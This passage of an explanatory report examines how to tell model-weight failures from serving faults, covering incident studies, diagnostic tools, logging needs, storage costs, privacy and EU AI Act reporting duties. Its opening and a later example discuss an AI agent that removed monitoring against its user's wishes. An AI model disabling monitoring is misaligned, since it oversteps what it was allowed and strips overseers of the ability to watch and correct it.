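Overcaution fits Kozloski's account better, but it does not make the behavior harmless. If the original request was still in the model's context, the model had information indicating that the removal went against the user's wishes. If the request had dropped out during a long task, the removal could have been a mistake. The complete input at the moment of removal would help distinguish these cases. None of the examples in Pearl's article includes repeated runs from a restored state.

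### Incentives to see a bug or a plot

A company may prefer to call a failure a bug, because a bug can be fixed and given an end date. A failure in the weights raises doubts about every product that uses them, and deliberate rationing or sabotage would be even more damaging to the company.

Admitting a bug can also hurt a company, and companies can be slow to do it. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. It later said it had made some of the changes for users' benefit, and only after that acknowledged three engineering missteps. Many users suspected that a shortage of computing power was the real cause. Anthropic told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure but that the problems had specific technical causes. Its dated list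 of changes deserves more weight than a general denial, because users can check their own logs against it.

Users can be biased too. Someone who has lost days of work may remember the errors that fit a pattern and forget the rest. Schirano said that Claude would admit to a "mistake" without explaining it, but such an admission is weak evidence, because an accused model may well apologize whether or not the accusation is true. Still, after the hidden safeguards in June, it was reasonable for users to ask whether Anthropic was restricting their work again.

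Outsiders often can't judge between the two sides. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection of cases, notes that incidents are harder to interpret because the public material about them often contains very little information. The July 2026 investigation reduced this problem by giving more than one organization access to the evidence. Researchers at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic analyzed the unredacted transcripts and published separate accounts. The institute also arranged to share the transcripts with METR, an independent evaluation group, for its own review.

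## What must be logged for each kind of attribution

A conversation transcript shows what the user and the model wrote, but not which server handled each request, which tokens a filter removed or which cache blocks the model read. Unless the serving system logs those details at the time, they will probably be gone when someone complains.

Ordinary monitoring is designed to catch services that crash or slow down. A web server attaches a status code to every response, such as 200 for success or 500 for an internal error. The monitoring software counts error codes, measures response times and alerts an engineer if either rises. If a flipped bit makes a model recommend the wrong dose of a medicine, the reply still arrives on time with a code of 200, so this monitoring misses the error.

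*Failure Atlas* (Pandey and Singh, July 2026) studies gateways, which are programs that pass an application's requests to several model providers. It classifies failures by whether monitoring would detect them. A failure is loud if it triggers a standard alarm, and silent if every response returns HTTP status 200 and every health check passes. The paper also assigns each failure to one of five layers: the network, the streaming of replies in small pieces, the stored state of a conversation, the model's behavior, and controls on cost and access.

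Their catalog has five entries, two of them silent. One is a bug in LiteLLM, an open-source gateway, that gave every tool call in a reply the number 0. If a model asked to read two files at once, the user's software joined the two requests into one invalid string. The error appeared only on the next turn, when the software sent the string back, and looked like a network problem.

Pandey and Singh found the other silent failure in their own test software, which switches conversations to a backup provider when the main one fails. With five conversations running at once, the model nearly always kept track of each one after the switch. With 100, it did so only about 28% of the time. The software kept all the histories in one shared store, which one conversation could change while another waited for a reply. The backup provider therefore received messages from the wrong conversations, but every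 response had HTTP status 200, which indicates success.

A person reading one of those conversations would have thought the model was confused, but a record of the messages the provider received would have revealed the mistake immediately. The bug was in test software connected to a simulated provider, so it shows how such a fault can arise but not how often it does.

The catalog lists no failures caused by the model's behavior, but this is little evidence of how common they are. Pandey and Singh, who work at a gateway vendor, accepted only failures with a fully understood mechanism, which excludes nearly all failures that come from the weights. They consider the lack of entries a finding about how hard such failures are to document.

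### Studies of incidents and diagnostic tools

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) analyzes all 156 high-severity incidents on a Microsoft inference platform from April to June 2025. It attributes about 60% to inference engine failures, mostly timeouts and resource exhaustion. Infrastructure problems such as bad machines caused 20%, model configuration 16% and operational mistakes 4%. Monitoring detected 74% of the incidents before a customer reported them.

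All 156 incidents behind these figures have an HTTP error code in the study's breakdown. Only about five involved invalid output caused by a configuration mistake. In one case the study describes, malformed speech output caused errors in the programs that tried to read it. The 74% detection rate therefore does not measure how well monitoring catches bad replies that look normal to software.

The engineers also gave each incident a single cause. When several contributed, they chose the one that appeared first in the incident summary, so the percentages can't show how often causes combined.

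Automated diagnostic tools have a similar limitation. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (March 2026) tested 24 methods for locating the source of a fault. They ran four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model and caused four kinds of problem, 30 times each: overloading a processor, using up memory, delaying network traffic by one second, and halving a GPU's power limit. Each method then ranked six components from most to least likely to be at fault.

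The table shows how often the first choice was correct for some of the methods. Metrics are measurements such as processor use, and traces record a request's path through the system.

| Method | Data used | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma | Metrics | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA | Metrics | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO | Metrics, logs and traces | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
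| MicroRank | Traces | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | None | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

Scheinert and colleagues conclude that methods combining several kinds of data were the most accurate. However, NSigma's first choice was correct much more often overall when it used metrics alone. No method reliably located the GPU problem, which slowed token generation but did not change the GPU's reported utilization or memory use.

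Most of the methods the team closely examined often wrongly attributed delays to the gateway at the front of the system, where the delays became visible. People can make the same mistake with a model because they see the problem in its reply.

None of the four faults changed what the model wrote. These methods would not have detected a sampler that drops the best token, because it needs no more memory or power than one that keeps it. The researchers also gave each method the time the fault began, which nobody knows when they start investigating a silent fault.

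### Records needed for each cause

The table lists the records that would let an investigator test each kind of cause.

| Possible cause | Record needed | Comparison it permits | What cannot be concluded without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token selection | Exact input and output token numbers, seed, sampler settings, tokens removed by constraints, and token probabilities before filtering | The server's choice of each token with a trusted copy's choice | Whether an odd token was a fault or an unlikely but correct draw |
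| Cache | Identifiers and hashes of the cache blocks used, and the size and members of each batch | The stored blocks with freshly computed ones | Whether damaged data or another request affected the reply |
| Input text | The assembled prompt, its token numbers, and the template and tokenizer versions | The input the model received with the intended input | Whether the model ignored an instruction or never received it |
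| Routing | The server, its chip and settings, and the router's reason for choosing it | The chosen server with the intended type, and failure rates across groups of servers | Whether the problem is limited to some servers |
| Configuration | Software versions, feature flags, default settings, and the date of every change | Failure rates on similar requests before and after a change | Whether a decline began with a particular change |
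| Model | The exact version of the weights, and everything needed to restore the request, including files and tool results | How often the failure recurs on a trusted system | Whether the weights produce the failure without the suspect server |

An investigator often needs several rows to settle one case. In the earlier example of an agent that turned off monitoring, the assembled prompt would still contain the user's instruction. Only the cache records could show that a damaged block hid it from the model.

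The server should save token probabilities before it applies filters or constraints. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 70% and a faulty filter drops it. A record made after the filter would show two or three plausible tokens whose probabilities add up to 100%, with no sign that a more likely one was missing. An investigator who has the input tokens and the weights can recompute the correct probabilities later, but not the incorrect ones the server used.

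A version name is weak evidence about the weights, because a server could have loaded a compressed copy under the same name. A hash of the loaded file would expose the substitution, but not a bit that flipped after loading. To detect that kind of damage, the server would have to recheck the weights in memory periodically.

The recording code should also run continuously. Anthropic's top-k bug could appear or disappear when engineers enabled debugging tools, so turning on recording only after a complaint may change the behavior being investigated.

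### Connecting a complaint to a server

These records are useful only if an investigator can match the ones from the same request. The product, the gateway and the server keep separate logs, and a busy service may handle thousands of requests a second. One solution is to give each request an identifier that every component copies into its log. vLLM's *OpenAI-Compatible Server* documentation describes a header that lets the calling program supply its own identifier, such as "sentiment-classification-00001". An agent can send hundreds of requests for one task, so its logs also need an identifier for the whole session.

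OpenAI's feedback command for Codex is a working example of such tracing. According to Tibo, users could label a conversation as a bug, a good result, a bad result or something else, and add a comment. The company also built internal tools to look up a report's details quickly.

OpenAI wanted enough reports to notice an unusual number from any one cluster or type of hardware. Suppose 100 reports arrive in a day from 20 clusters with equal traffic, an average of five each. If one cluster has 15, chance is an unlikely explanation, because it would produce such a cluster on fewer than one day in 200. But 15 reports would not be unusual if that cluster handled three times as much traffic as each of the others.

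A product's version number can also narrow down the cause. InfoQ reports that version 2.1.116 of Claude Code, released on April 20, 2026, had fixes for all three of that spring's problems. An engineer who receives a complaint about a later version can look for a different cause.

vLLM's setting for returning token numbers, described earlier, has been available since version 0.10.2. The prompt's numbers include everything the chat template added. A developer has to request them each time, but software can do this automatically. Agent Lightning, a training tool from Microsoft Research, adds the setting to every request and stores the results. Token numbers cover much of the input-text row in the table, but they do not identify the server, the batch or the cache blocks.

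### What the records would cost to store

Scheinert and colleagues sent requests with an average of 512 prompt tokens and 256 reply tokens, which they considered typical of a question-and-answer chat. A token number fits in 4 bytes, so logging the tokens of one request and its reply takes 768 × 4 bytes, or about 3 kilobytes. Logging the 20 most likely tokens and their probabilities, also at 4 bytes each, takes 160 bytes for each token of the reply.

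| Record | Per request | Per million requests |
|---|---|---|
| Token numbers for the prompt and reply | 3.1 KB | 3.1 GB |
| Probability of each chosen token | 1.0 KB | 1.0 GB |
| Top-20 tokens and probabilities for the reply | 41 KB | 41 GB |
| Probabilities for a whole vocabulary of 150,000 tokens | 154 MB | 154 TB |

Token numbers and top-20 lists together take 44 gigabytes per million requests. The commercial platform that Nixon and colleagues studied handled 6.12 billion requests in a year. If those requests were as long as the ones here, a year of token numbers would take about 19 terabytes, roughly the capacity of one large hard drive. Adding the top-20 lists would bring the total to about 270 terabytes. A large company could store either amount, but not every probability. The activation fingerprints described earlier would add at most about 8 gigabytes per million requests.

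Agent logs take more storage because agents resend the whole conversation with each request. Suppose the first request in a session has 10,000 tokens and each of the next 99 adds 500. Storing every request in full takes 3.5 million token IDs, or 14 megabytes. Storing the first request and then only the additions takes 59,500 token IDs, or about 0.24 megabytes.

This saving depends on the earlier part of the conversation staying the same, so the logging software has to check that it does. The check would also help find faults. When Claude Code's bug deleted old reasoning, each new request no longer began with the previous conversation, and the log would have recorded the mismatch on the first affected turn.

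### Privacy limits

Complete records contain everything users typed, including medical questions, business plans and passwords. Token IDs are as sensitive as the text, because anyone with the tokenizer can convert them back.

Anthropic's engineers had trouble finding examples of the 2025 faults because the company's internal controls "limit how and when engineers can access user interactions with Claude", particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback (quoted in Willison, 2025).

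If engineers open only the conversations that users submit, as with Codex's feedback command, users decide what to share. But users can report only the problems they notice, and a silent fault may produce a wrong answer that looks right. The server also has to save the technical records in advance, whether or not a report follows.

A company could therefore keep full records for a short time and preserve those for responses that users report. At the volume and request length used above, a week of token numbers and top-20 lists would take about 5 terabytes. A day or two might be too short, because in May 2025 a quarter of the incidents that Ranganathan and colleagues studied took more than about 49 hours to bring under control.

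Even a week of logs would not cover a slow investigation. Anthropic's routing error began on August 5, 2025, and complaints rose sharply on August 29, when a one-week log would have reached back only to August 22. The company could keep less sensitive details for longer, such as the server, the software version and the length of the prompt. Those details alone would have been enough to find short requests on servers meant for long ones.

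Hashes let engineers compare two texts without reading either. If the product layer and the server each save a hash of the prompt, a mismatch shows that the prompt changed between them. A single hash of the whole prompt cannot show where the change is. It also cannot show whether the change matters, since a harmless extra line break changes the hash as much as a missing instruction does.

Hashing the prompt in blocks, rather than as a whole, shows roughly where two prompts first differ. If each block is 16 tokens and the first 99 hashes match but the hundredth does not, the first difference is somewhere in tokens 1,585 to 1,600. But short blocks are easier to guess, because someone could hash millions of likely phrases and look for a match. Mixing a secret key into each hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

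A program could also run the trusted-copy check on private conversations and show engineers only the scores. The engineers would learn which servers produced improbable tokens without seeing what anyone wrote. To find out why, they might still need a conversation they could read, either from a user who agreed to share it or from the company's own tests.

### Legal duties to record and report

The EU's AI Act includes duties to report serious incidents and keep logs, but some of them do not apply yet. The Act defines a serious incident as any "incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that causes certain harms, even indirectly (quoted in European Commission draft guidance, 2025). This definition concerns the whole system, so it can cover a serving fault as well as a failure that comes from the weights.

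The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 73* requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities as soon as they establish a link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. They must normally report within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within 10 days if someone died, and some incidents have a two-day limit. Providers do not have to know which part of the system failed, and they can submit an incomplete report first.

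After reporting, the provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Restarting a server to see whether a fault disappears could fall under this rule, because it would destroy a damaged cache block. The article does not specify how the rule applies to an emergency rollback intended to stop further harm. It also does not use the term "root cause" or list the records a provider must keep.

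The European Commission's *Article 12* requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, with traceability appropriate to the system's purpose. This general standard does not mention token numbers, seeds or cache blocks. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly on personal data, provides otherwise.

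These two logging duties were not yet in effect in December 2026. The amending regulation, in the text from the Council of the EU (2026), postponed them to December 2, 2027, for some high-risk systems and August 2, 2028, for others. Article 73 keeps the Act's general start date of August 2, 2026. But the regulation also postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so the practical effect of Article 73 before December 2027 is uncertain.

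Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, a category meant for the most capable models, have separate duties. They must "keep track of, document, and report" relevant information about serious incidents and possible corrective measures, as set out in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the obligations for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025.

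The voluntary code of practice that providers can use to demonstrate compliance includes a root cause analysis, though Article 55 does not mention a root cause either. According to the code's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the analysis should describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, including the inputs. Signatories must include it in the final report, which is due within 60 days after the company resolves the incident. The initial report, due within 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, does not include the analysis. Signatories must keep the documentation for at least five years.

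Under the code, signatories provide this information "to the best of their knowledge", and the code does not list server, cache or sampler records. A company that never made such records could therefore submit an analysis that does not establish whether the model or the serving system was at fault.

The amendment took effect on July 27, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It also lets the EU's AI Office order operators of the AI systems it supervises directly to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance with the Act. Such an order could stop a company from deleting its logs on schedule during an investigation, but it could not recover details the company never recorded.
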